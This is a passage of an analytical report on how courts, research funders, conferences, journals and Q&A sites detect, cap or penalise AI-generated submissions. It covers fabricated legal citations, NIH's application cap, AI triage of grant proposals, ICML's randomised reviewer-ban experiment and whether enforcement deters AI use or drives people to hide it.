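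Both *N* and *c* have probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Checking has also become easier. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool for looking up a citation and a developer version that can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more suspicious.

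The count has started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models, which would lower *e* without any action by the courts.

Some of the decline may also be due to a delay in finding cases. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves about 940 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 of those after December. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

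Errors that are harder to find may also be replacing fake cases. Elrod observes that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements about real cases. The Ninth Circuit thinks these errors could do more damage to the profession in the long run, because a quick search doesn't expose them.

Researchers could test deterrence more fairly by checking every citation in a random sample of briefs, regardless of who got caught. They would sample briefs from before and after a court imposed a well-publicised penalty, and do the same for courts that had imposed none. They would then learn how *e* had changed without having to guess *N* or *c*.

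Threats may also have a limited effect because a penalty deters people who know they are taking a risk, and many of these lawyers apparently didn't know their citations were false. Sethi and Rounds said their firm prohibited AI, but the rule failed because neither of them read the cases. An order to check every citation addresses that failure more directly than a higher fine does.

### People without lawyers

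People who represent themselves often can't afford a lawyer and can't easily tell when a chatbot is wrong about the law. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, says it is "no wonder" that they depend on free or cheap AI tools and calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports a concern from Australia that a strict ban could restrict access to justice and would be unrealistic to enforce.

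Many judges are lenient towards people who represent themselves. In October 2025, a woman suing United Airlines in Colorado received only a warning although her filings contained five fabricated cases, according to Charlotin's database. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges have also avoided large fines for non-lawyers. Leniency seems right for a first mistake, because a $2,500 fine is an embarrassment for most lawyers but could be several months' savings for someone who can't afford a lawyer.

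But leniency shifts the burden to other people. The $8,044 award in Oregon was about $1,340 per fake citation, and an opponent who has to spend that much may be no richer than the person who filed the brief. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), another Oregon case, the court struck out a brief with fabricated quotations and refused a rewritten one because the opponent would have had to answer the argument again. Other litigants lose too, because time spent on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases," as the Oregon Supreme Court wrote in the order OPB quotes.

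A court can reduce the conflict by catching fakes earlier. If clerks ran a citation checker when a document arrived, they could return it with the missing cases marked before anyone had to answer it. Making someone who refiled the same fakes pay the opponent's costs would then be easier to justify, because that person had been warned. A person would still have to check each flagged citation, as with the reference lists of scientific papers. Florida's Supreme Court has put more of the work on the people filing. Since May 2026, its rules have required them to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

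Dismissing the case is the hardest penalty to justify, especially when the litigant did not cause the problem. The Ninth Circuit granted the petition of Sethi and Rounds's clients, a family seeking asylum, despite the false citations, and punished the lawyers separately seven months later. If the court had dismissed the case instead, a family with a valid argument for asylum would have lost because of a brief they did not write.

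### What other gatekeepers can borrow

The courts' practice suggests that a penalty should reflect both the harm and how the person responded when someone raised the problem. Oregon's formula makes fines predictable, but it treats a fake case in a footnote the same as one the whole argument depends on. arXiv's standard one-year suspension has a similar weakness. A gatekeeper could publish a normal penalty and list what would raise or lower it, such as repetition, a cover-up or a quick correction.

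Courts also try to match each person's penalty to what that person did. In *Couvrette*, a local lawyer who said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs had to pay 15% of the fees and costs, because he had failed to take a meaningful part in the case. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. ICML penalized co-authors too when it rejected papers because one author had broken the reviewing rules. It could have barred that author from submitting for a year and let the co-authors keep their paper.

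An American court normally issues an order to show cause before it punishes lawyers. The order tells them what they may have done wrong and invites them to explain why they should not be punished. Hersh received a list of every suspect quotation and statement. Sethi and Rounds could have asked for an evidentiary hearing but did not. A journal or prize can give similar notice in a letter that also names the possible penalty.

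Written reasons let the next accused person see how the gatekeeper treated similar cases, and they make it easier to notice if it punishes newcomers more harshly than well-known people. They need some care, because they can spread the fake material they reproduce. Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to the *Mata* ruling, and according to UNC Law Library, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first added the full text of the fake case with working links, then replaced it with an image. Smaller gatekeepers also have to consider the people they name. A lawyer holds a public licence, and future clients have an interest in knowing about misconduct, but a conference can usually explain why it rejected a paper without publishing who wrote it.

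## Limiting how much people may submit

Before a gatekeeper can punish anyone, somebody has to read the submission and gather evidence. A gatekeeper that receives more than it can check may instead limit how much each person submits, or make submitting harder or more expensive. Neither measure requires knowing who or what wrote the work. Large numbers of submissions put especially strong pressure on research funders, who are expected to assess every eligible application.

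### NIH's cap

In a July 2025 notice, NIH said it would refuse applications substantially developed by AI and limit each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year. Renewals and resubmissions count towards the six, but training and conference grants don't. NIH explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

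NIH also wrote that it would use the latest technology to detect AI-generated applications, but it didn't name a detector or give an error rate. If it detects AI after awarding a grant, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, the federal office that oversees misconduct inquiries. Meanwhile, NIH can disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. If a detector wrongly flags an application, the researcher could lose money before anyone has established misconduct.

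Universities do some of the enforcement. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* says that before the university forwards an application, investigators must certify that AI did not substantially develop any section. NIH's notices on the policy give no count of applications refused or grants ended because of AI, so it is hard to judge whether its restriction on AI has had any effect.

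The cap is much easier to enforce, but it affects few people. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Suppose 1,000 people submit 1,500 applications, and 13 of those people submit ten each. A cap of six would remove 52 applications, or 3.5%. The cap limits the investigator with 40 applications, but it makes little difference if thousands of people each submit one more than before.

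### A record number of applications

By September 2026, a year after the cap took effect, NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for the round ending in January 2027, not yet counting those for small business grants. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) gives the previous record as 33,640, set in the round that ended in May 2026.

To cope, most review committees will discuss only 30–35% of their applications instead of about half. If all of them did, they would discuss about 10,500 to 12,250 of the 35,000 applications instead of about 17,500. NIH will still consider funding the middle third, which it labels "competitive but not discussed". Each application still gets written critiques from three reviewers, more than 100,000 in total. The change therefore saves meeting time but little reading time, and applicants in the middle third lose the chance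 that one reviewer will correct another's mistake in discussion.

Some of the pressure has causes other than AI. The US government shutdown of October and November 2025 forced NIH to cancel more than 370 review meetings covering over 24,000 applications. NIH then announced emergency measures (NIH, 2025). In April 2026, it still said it was discussing fewer applications because of the missed meetings. In September, it kept the same measures but cited the unprecedented number of applications, so the shutdown no longer explains why NIH needs them.

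Another cause is that NIH has begun to pay for more projects in full at the start instead of year by year, which leaves less money for other applicants in the same year. The figures below come from *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The first two totals for new and competing awards are calculated from the report's percentages.

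| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants awarded | about 64,000 | just under 58,500 | about 56,600 |
| New and competing awards | about 16,000 | about 13,000 | 15,680 |
| Share of competing research project grants with multiyear funding | 10% | 25% | 22% |

In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026), the biomedical scientist who blogs as DrugMonkey puts the success rate for NIH grant applications at about 13% in fiscal 2025, down from about 20%. Many applications with excellent scores went unfunded, and DrugMonkey describes a "barrage" of them being resubmitted. If each application has an independent chance *p* of success, a researcher who keeps applying needs 1/*p* attempts on average to win a grant, which is 5 attempts at 20% and 7.7 at 13%. The lower success rate could therefore produce about 50% more applications per grant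 even if no one used AI.

A lower success rate also makes the cap stricter than it looks. Someone who submits six applications has a 74% chance of winning at least one grant if each has a 20% chance, but only a 57% chance if each has a 13% chance. This matters most to researchers who have to pay their own salaries out of grants.

Applications have also risen in countries that had no shutdown. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute, found that applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Wilsdon thinks generative AI is probably behind a significant part of this, though he and Rees write that they can't yet establish the link exactly. Research on Research Institute's *Could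 agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports increases ranging from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Applicants to both schemes could use the same chatbots, so something else must explain much of the difference.

Weak applications are also becoming harder to find. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that the Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme's 70% quality threshold now removes only about 5% of proposals, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The scheme also receives many more proposals than it did then.

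### The funder that let AI reject half

In 2026, CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers, narrowed down its proposals more quickly by using an AI tool to reject half of them before any person had read them. CRANE is funded through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, and had about £580,000 to distribute, enough for 11 projects of the largest size. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported academics' dismay on 25 September. Ten days later, CRANE promised to look again at every application, according to Jones's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

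The organisers' best defence is that they had warned applicants. In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) allowed applicants to write with AI and reserved the right to use AI "in initial assessment". But it also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions, so applicants could reasonably have expected a person to read their proposal. When a tool alone rejects a proposal, no reviewer is accountable for the judgement.

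CRANE already limited each member to leading one proposal. It had only six weeks between the deadline and the planned announcement. But the longest proposals were 4,000 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read, so one person could have read 100 rejected proposals in about 27 hours even if all were that long.

Research on similar tools suggests that rejecting half of the proposals is reckless. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the funding panels' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If scores follow a bell curve, a tool with a correlation of 0.26 that rejected the lower half would reject about 31% of the proposals that reviewers placed in their top tenth. If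 it rejected only the lowest tenth, it would reject about 3.5% of those top proposals. Yusuf suggests using such scores to help identify the weakest proposals, not to replace the panel. CRANE's tool may have been better than these fairly small models, but applicants had no way to know.

A human check can limit the damage, as at Spain's La Caixa Foundation. Its algorithms flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals as having little chance, and two people reviewed the flags and restored 46, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The foundation funded 34 of the 638 proposals that went to specialist review. If the restored proposals were funded at the same rate as the others, two or three of them won. The check was worth making for those few, and specialists still had 76 fewer proposals to review.

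### UKRI's rule and its other limits

UKRI itself is moving more slowly toward AI assessment. In September 2026, it announced a trial in which AI will assess past applications. Researchers will compare the AI's conclusions with the decisions people made, and no applicant can lose a grant because of the result.

UKRI's rule for applicants also differs from NIH's, because the penalties depend on misconduct and not on how much of the text AI developed. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets it reject an application, remove the person from a funded project, or bar them from applying for any period, "including indefinitely", if an allegation of research misconduct arising from AI use is upheld at least in part. This avoids disputes about whether AI "substantially" developed a section, but it doesn't limit the number of honest applications.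 Rees and Wilsdon reject bans on AI in grant writing as impossible to police. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees warns that if AI agents both write and review applications, funders will be measuring how well agents imitate past winners.

UKRI limits the number of applications through what it calls demand management. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, gives the example of a doctoral training scheme that let each organisation lead only one application. The university then has to choose among its own researchers, which shifts the work of selection from the funder to the university. An earlier review for UKRI warned that universities may choose less carefully than a funder would. A junior researcher who is not selected may never learn why and cannot appeal to the funder.

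Gatekeepers can also limit resubmissions. When UKRI's environmental research council adopted such a limit, critics warned that it would damage careers by creating "single points of failure", according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned*. UKRI replied that applicants put extra pressure on assessors by using them to improve a proposal through repeated attempts. That argument is fair if rejection means the proposal was poor, but a one-chance rule is unfair to applicants whose excellent proposals are turned down for lack of money, as has happened at NIH.

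UKRI also plans to make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Applying then takes more time but costs no more money, and the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. The extra work is hardest on people with little spare time, and it gives unwilling reviewers a reason to use a chatbot, as ICML discovered with its reciprocal reviewers.

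Rees and Wilsdon would give more weight to the researcher's track record and less to the proposal, since a record is harder to generate than a text. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, object that a record partly reflects earlier funding. They cite a 2018 Dutch study of early-career applicants, in which those who scored just above the line for a grant received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years as those who scored just below it, partly because the latter applied less often. Trattner and LaRosa propose small grants for preparing a project, so that people without data or partners can build a record.

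### Closing, charging and vouching

Gatekeepers outside research funding have used blunter measures. *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and some 700 others in under three weeks. Closing hurts unknown writers most, because editors can still ask authors they know for stories. The magazine reopened to submissions the next month. It still refuses AI-assisted stories, but it absorbs the extra work rather than charging a submission fee.

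arXiv's requirement that new authors find an endorser works against newcomers who submit on a chatbot's advice. It also excludes a careful amateur, or a scientist at a small college, who knows nobody on arXiv.

Entry fees deter people who submit mainly in the hope of money. Such a person submits if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the reward and *c* the cost of submitting, including any fee. If a magazine pays $600 for a story and accepts one in 200, a submission is worth $3 on average, so a $5 fee would put off anyone who generates stories for profit. But a 13% chance of a $500,000 grant is worth $65,000, and no fee that a funder could decently charge would matter.

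A fee also falls hardest on the poor. At the reading speed and wage assumed earlier for a contest, one reading of a 5,000-word story costs about $13. A fee of that size would pay for the reader, but it is more than four days' income for someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence made its 2026 fee of $100 per paper gentler by waiving it when none of a paper's authors had another submission.

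Gatekeepers can also stop taking applications. The MacArthur Foundation, which gives its fellows $800,000 each, has relied on nominations from people it invites since long before chatbots existed. It doesn't have to screen large numbers of applications, but people whom no nominator knows can't put themselves forward.

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, instead stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, because AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were wearing them out. They had paid more than $100,000 since 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one report in 20 had been real in 2025. Anyone can still report a flaw, but a skilled researcher without a salary may now look for flaws in the software of a company that pays, and the maintainers may hear about a real flaw in curl later, or never.

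### Limits compared with detection

Capping submissions has a great advantage over using a detector, because nobody is accused of using AI. Suppose 10,000 honest people apply to a funder. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of them puts 100 people under suspicion. A cap of six applications restricts 130, if it affects 1.3% of applicants as NIH's figure suggests. Those 130 are harmed less, because they can still submit six applications each and their reputations are intact, while the 100 may lose the application and have to defend their honesty.

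Caps rarely affect people who submit little, which usually includes newcomers. Requiring an endorsement, an invitation or a track record puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because it selects people by whom they know or what they have already achieved. An unknown writer or an independent scientist may be better off facing a detector with a low error rate and a fair appeal, since they can at least submit. People who are wrongly flagged can also complain, and the gatekeeper can count the complaints. People who never found an endorser or couldn't afford the fee leave no record, so a gatekeeper may believe that the barrier does no harm.

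However, a cap doesn't separate honest submissions from generated ones. It allows six machine-written applications just as it allows six human-written ones, and a laboratory that wants to submit more can name a junior colleague as the leader. A contest that bans AI-generated entries would still need to check its likely winners.

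## Whether enforcement changes behaviour or hides it

Checking the likely winners can remove some AI-generated entries, but gatekeepers also hope that checks influence people who never get caught. Under the deterrence hypothesis, a visible chance of getting caught makes people use AI less where it is banned, and others keep trusting the process because somebody enforces the rule. Under the concealment hypothesis, people use AI as much as before but stop declaring it and try to hide it.

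An AI detector can't tell these apart by itself. Leaving false flags aside,

share of submissions flagged = *b* × *d*

where *b* is the base rate and *d* the detection rate. Deterrence lowers *b* and concealment lowers *d*. Suppose 40% of reviewers break a ban and a detector catches 80% of them, so it flags 32% of reviews. The organisers then announce a penalty, and the detector flags only 16%. Perhaps half of the rule-breakers stopped using AI. Or perhaps all of them carried on, and half of those whom the detector used to catch learned to disguise the text.

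Other measurements can separate the two.

| Measurement | If people are deterred | If people hide their use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions that a detector flags | Falls | Falls |
| Use that people admit in an anonymous survey | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Declarations, where the rule allows some AI use | Fall no faster than use does | Fall although use doesn't |
| Demand for help with removing signs of AI | Stays the same or falls | Rises |

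Nobody seems to have run the cleanest test of whether enforcement changes behaviour or hides it, which would randomly assign people to no ban, a ban that nobody checks, or a ban with publicised checks. He and Bu found that AI text rose equally fast in journals with and without a policy, but this doesn't settle the question because nearly all the journals with a policy only asked authors to declare AI use. The number of court decisions about fake citations has fallen recently, but better AI models may explain that.

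### A ban at ten cancer journals

In late 2023, the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research banned peer reviewers from using generative AI. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, two of the association's staff, Evanko and Di Natale, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts, almost as many methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments, all submitted to ten of the journals from 2021 through 2024. The detector wrongly flagged only 4 of 12,908 reviewer comments from before ChatGPT's release.

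Detections in reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban began, and then started rising again. In 2024, the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 a quarter.

Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is 26%. With counts this small, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 12 about one time in five. The evidence for a real dip is somewhat stronger than that, because detections had been climbing until then, but the dip lasted about one quarter.

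The rebound doesn't fit either hypothesis well. Reviewers deterred by the ban would have kept avoiding AI, and those hiding their use would not have left detectable text. A simpler explanation is that many reviewers forgot the ban, never read it or noticed that nothing happened to people who broke it. The study mentions no penalties. It also has no comparison group of similar journals without a ban, so it can't show whether the ban slowed the growth of AI use.

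The results suggest that authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries have the most reason to hide their use of AI. They were more than twice as likely as other authors to have used it, and the detector could not distinguish translation or editing from text that a model wrote from scratch. The detector flagged 23% of abstracts in 2024, and editors were much more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI text. Those manuscripts may have been weaker in other ways, but an author who hears of this pattern will still want the text to look human.

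### Two rules at one conference

ICML provides much better evidence, because in 2026 its organisers decided at random which rule some reviewers had to follow. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. About half of the reviewers had said they would follow either Policy A, which banned LLMs, or Policy B, which allowed limited help. The organisers took those whose assigned papers all permitted Policy B and randomly placed 1,008 under Policy A and 912 under Policy B. The researchers later ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group.

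Pangram labelled 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the looser rule, a difference of about 13 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. So the ban changed what reviewers submitted, but more than half of the reviews under it still showed signs of AI. Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram labelled only 59% of reviews as human-written.

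False flags probably explain little of this, since Pangram rarely flags reviews that people wrote without help. But some reviews may have been flagged because the reviewers used grammar checkers, which the ban allowed.

Kim and colleagues also report how often the planted phrases appeared under each rule, and how many reviewers admitted in an anonymous survey that July to using an LLM.

| Measurement | Ban | Limited use allowed | How reviewers came under each rule |
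|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed" | 51.8% | 64.6% | At random |
| Reviews with the planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% | Partly by choice |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% | Partly by choice |

If the ban had only reduced the number of people using AI, without changing how they used it, all three figures would be lower under the ban by the same proportion. Instead they are lower by about 20%, 50% and 75%. Much of this difference arises because no reviewer who strongly preferred to use LLMs was in the group under the ban, so the second and third rows exaggerate its effect.

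Only 22.5% of the reviewers surveyed admitted to breaking the ban, although Pangram found signs of AI in about half of the reviews. The survey reached an unusually conscientious group. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and 41% of those who did said they had won the conference's top reviewing award, which went to 25% of all reviewers. The researchers had also excluded everyone caught by the planted phrases. The survey was anonymous, but it came four months after the conference had publicly rejected 497 papers, and some respondents probably still hid their AI use, so the 22.5% is best read as a minimum.

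In the same survey, 62% of the 609 reviewers who gave a reason for not using an LLM mentioned following the policy. This supports the idea that bans change behaviour, but it doesn't show that fear of getting caught was the cause, since many people follow a rule because they agreed to it. Those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about where the line was, none of which a harsher penalty would fix.

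Even under the looser rule, Policy B, 36.5% of reviewers reported using an LLM in at least one way that it forbade. About a quarter had the LLM suggest feedback or questions, and 15% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

The experiment tested a ban together with a threat, because the organisers had warned reviewers that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own papers. People were also discussing the hidden instructions publicly for most of the review period. A future conference could separate the effects of the ban and the threat by reminding a random half of the reviewers under a ban that it checks for violations, then comparing detector results and anonymous answers between the two groups.

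### Bans on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 websites where volunteers answer one another's questions on subjects from programming to cooking. Its largest site, Stack Overflow, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot appeared. By April 2023, 18 of the network's sites had bans. Volunteer moderators used detectors and their own judgement to identify AI answers. They removed these answers and could suspend the people who posted them.

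*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of the sites with 85 similar ones that had no ban. Its difference-in-differences design measures how much more the sites with bans changed than the others over the same weeks. A detector rated 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as more than 90% likely to be AI-generated. The two groups had similar rates before the bans, but afterwards the rate fell sharply on sites with a ban and rose slightly on the others.

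This is evidence that the bans reduced how much recognisable AI text readers saw. It is weaker evidence that people stopped posting it, because moderators were deleting AI answers at the same time. Anyone who rewrote a chatbot's answer well enough to evade the moderators' detectors may also have evaded the researchers' detector.

*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) reports that the use of words that language models overuse, such as "ensure", "essential" and "furthermore", rose about 14% above its earlier trend across 170 sites in 2023. The rise was about 29% on the third of sites where people had edited answers least before ChatGPT, and there was no rise on the third where they had edited most. People on the heavily edited sites may have used chatbots less, or they may have used them just as much and edited out the typical words. The study had no data on chatbot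 use, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Evidence of hiding

The most direct report of concealment is in The Scholarly Kitchen, where Avi Staiman describes "a surge in requests to de-AI texts" at his editing company. The clients wrote or translated their papers with AI and fear that a detector or an observant editor will notice.

This is an anecdote from someone with a commercial interest, and it comes without numbers. More AI-written papers would bring more such requests even if each author were no more afraid than before. Some of the work is also hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, because repairing a stiff machine translation both improves the paper and removes signs of AI. Still, Staiman's clients apparently asked for the signs to be removed, which is different from asking for better English.

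Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. More than half reported concealing their use and presenting AI output as their own. Employees may behave differently from people who submit papers or stories, and the survey doesn't show that enforcement made anyone more secretive. People have a reason to hide AI use even without a ban, because disclosing it carries a social penalty.

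Researchers have measured how well rewriting tools fool detectors, but not how often enforcement leads people to use them. To find out, someone would have to count the people using these tools before and after a gatekeeper began checking, and compare the change with that at a similar gatekeeper that didn't check.

Planted phrases will become less useful for measuring whether enforcement changes behaviour. Several respondents to ICML's survey called the method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. If they are right, the next conference that uses it will catch fewer people even if just as many break the rule, so the lower count would not prove deterrence.

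Honest writers also have reasons to change how they write. Staiman lists frequent dashes and near-perfect English with little substance among the signs that journal editors associate with AI. A scientist who has always liked dashes might now avoid them. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a group of peer reviewers promise to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They ask reviewers to have reasonable grounds but deliberately recommend no method or standard of evidence. They oppose rejecting a paper on such evidence alone, but an author whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could still have trouble finding reviewers and never learn why.

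There is little evidence that honest writers have changed their style. Ma and colleagues found that questions and answers became longer and more personal after the Stack Exchange bans. They interpret this as people putting in more effort because human contributions were in demand. But people may also have wanted to look human, or the average may have changed because impersonal AI answers were removed. The study covers posts in general, not just those by people known to have written without AI, so it can't show how many honest writers changed their prose out of fear.

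### Trust in the gatekeeper

No experiment seems to have tested whether banning AI or punishing its use changes how much people trust a gatekeeper. Surveys often measure which rules people want. Most people in Deezer's survey, for example, wanted labels on AI music, but people can want a label without trusting the company that applies it. Researchers could test trust better by telling a random half of a group of readers or authors that a journal had banned AI or punished someone for using it, then asking the whole group how much they trusted the journal's decisions.

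The closest available evidence comes from Stack Exchange, where the number of questions rose by about 13% after a ban, compared with similar sites. Ma and colleagues argue that people asked more because they expected reliable answers from other people. The increase occurred only on sites about subjects outside science and technology, where it was more than 20%. This makes sense if people value another person's experience more when they ask about a relationship or a foreign custom than when they ask about a formula.

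The bans also meant that fewer of the people who asked questions got a satisfactory answer quickly. The share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 16%. On the non-technical sites it fell by 6.7 points, or about a third. The number of answers per question didn't clearly change.

The increase in questions is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that trust rose. The study covered only about four months. Ma and colleagues cite contrary research by Wang and Zheng, who found that both questions and answers declined after the ban in communities dominated by Stack Overflow.

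At ICML, authors insisted on reviews under the ban for 29% of main-track papers. This probably understates how many preferred it, because those who insisted on the ban also had to follow it as reviewers. Only 16% of reviewers preferred the ban for themselves, while 34% preferred the looser rule and half would accept either. Authors and reviewers at such a conference are largely the same people, so some apparently wanted a freedom for themselves that they didn't want their own reviewers to have.

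Confidentiality is another reason for authors to care about a ban. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, written by the editors of two medical journals, explains that reviewers who upload a manuscript to a chatbot share unpublished work with the company behind it. It describes two disputes in which researchers questioned whether discoveries announced by AI companies had drawn on work that scientists had shared with the companies' models. The companies deny it. Whoever is right, authors who worry about this may hesitate to send a journal new results unless it forbids reviewers to upload them.

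Enforcement can also reduce trust. The Transmitter reported that reviewers complained publicly when NeurIPS hid instructions in its papers. These complaints show that some people felt deceived, but not how many, or whether they refused to review the following year. A conference could find out by comparing how often reviewers return after years with hidden checks and after years without them.

### Punishing use or judging the work

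The ICML chairs based their case for enforcement on trust between colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that as the field changes, "the thing we must protect most actively is our trust in each other." On this view, a reviewer who promised not to use an LLM and then used one has done something wrong even if the review is excellent. If the argument is right, fewer reviewers will break the ban after the penalties, and authors who want AI-free reviews will be more confident of getting them. There are no results yet from a later ICML to test either prediction.

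The main alternative is to ignore how people work and judge only what they submit. A scientific journal reviewer argued for this in a comment in The Scholarly Kitchen. Many of ICML's respondents likewise wanted to hold reviewers accountable for what they sign. Some proposed that people who write poor or clearly AI-generated reviews should have their own papers rejected or be banned for several years.

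If judging the work is enough, a ban on AI should make little difference to which papers a conference accepts. ICML's experiment appears to support this. Besides randomising reviewers, the organisers randomly chose 1,686 papers whose authors allowed the looser rule and put them under the ban. They accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of those left under the looser rule. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

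However, the two rules led to only modest differences in AI use, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Among 940 papers with reviews from both randomised groups of reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071 points. The ban reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI by only 0.128. If it affected scores only through those reviews, then

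effect of AI use on a score = difference between the groups / 0.128

which gives a range from about −0.5 to 0.6 points. An LLM could therefore have moved an individual reviewer's score by half a point, enough to matter for a borderline paper, without the experiment detecting it.

Judging the work alone, with no penalty for using AI, seems unlikely to make people more open about it, though supporters of this approach might expect it to. Few authors declare AI use even at journals that already permit it, and this may not change while they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of them.

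The approach also depends on people being able to recognise good work. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the looser rule when the organisers randomised papers, but not when they randomised reviewers. Papers under the looser rule received reviews about 7% longer, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at NeurIPS in which people preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. A chatbot that pads a review could therefore raise its rating without making it more helpful. The journal reviewer who wanted to judge only the work said that a fellow reviewer had recommended acceptance in a generic paragraph that appeared to come from a chatbot, and that the publisher still passed it on with the other reviews.

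Judging only the work also does nothing about a reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript to a chatbot but writes a thoughtful review.

Some survey respondents said they would change their preferred policy if reviewers didn't fully comply, but in different directions. Some favoured a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand. Others wanted to allow broad use and check the quality of reviews, because they thought unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Checking quality would still require a fair way to punish bad reviews. ICML's organisers could calculate the chance of falsely accusing someone using a planted phrase, but they have no comparable figure for wrongly judging a review to be bad, and experts often disagree about which reviews are bad.
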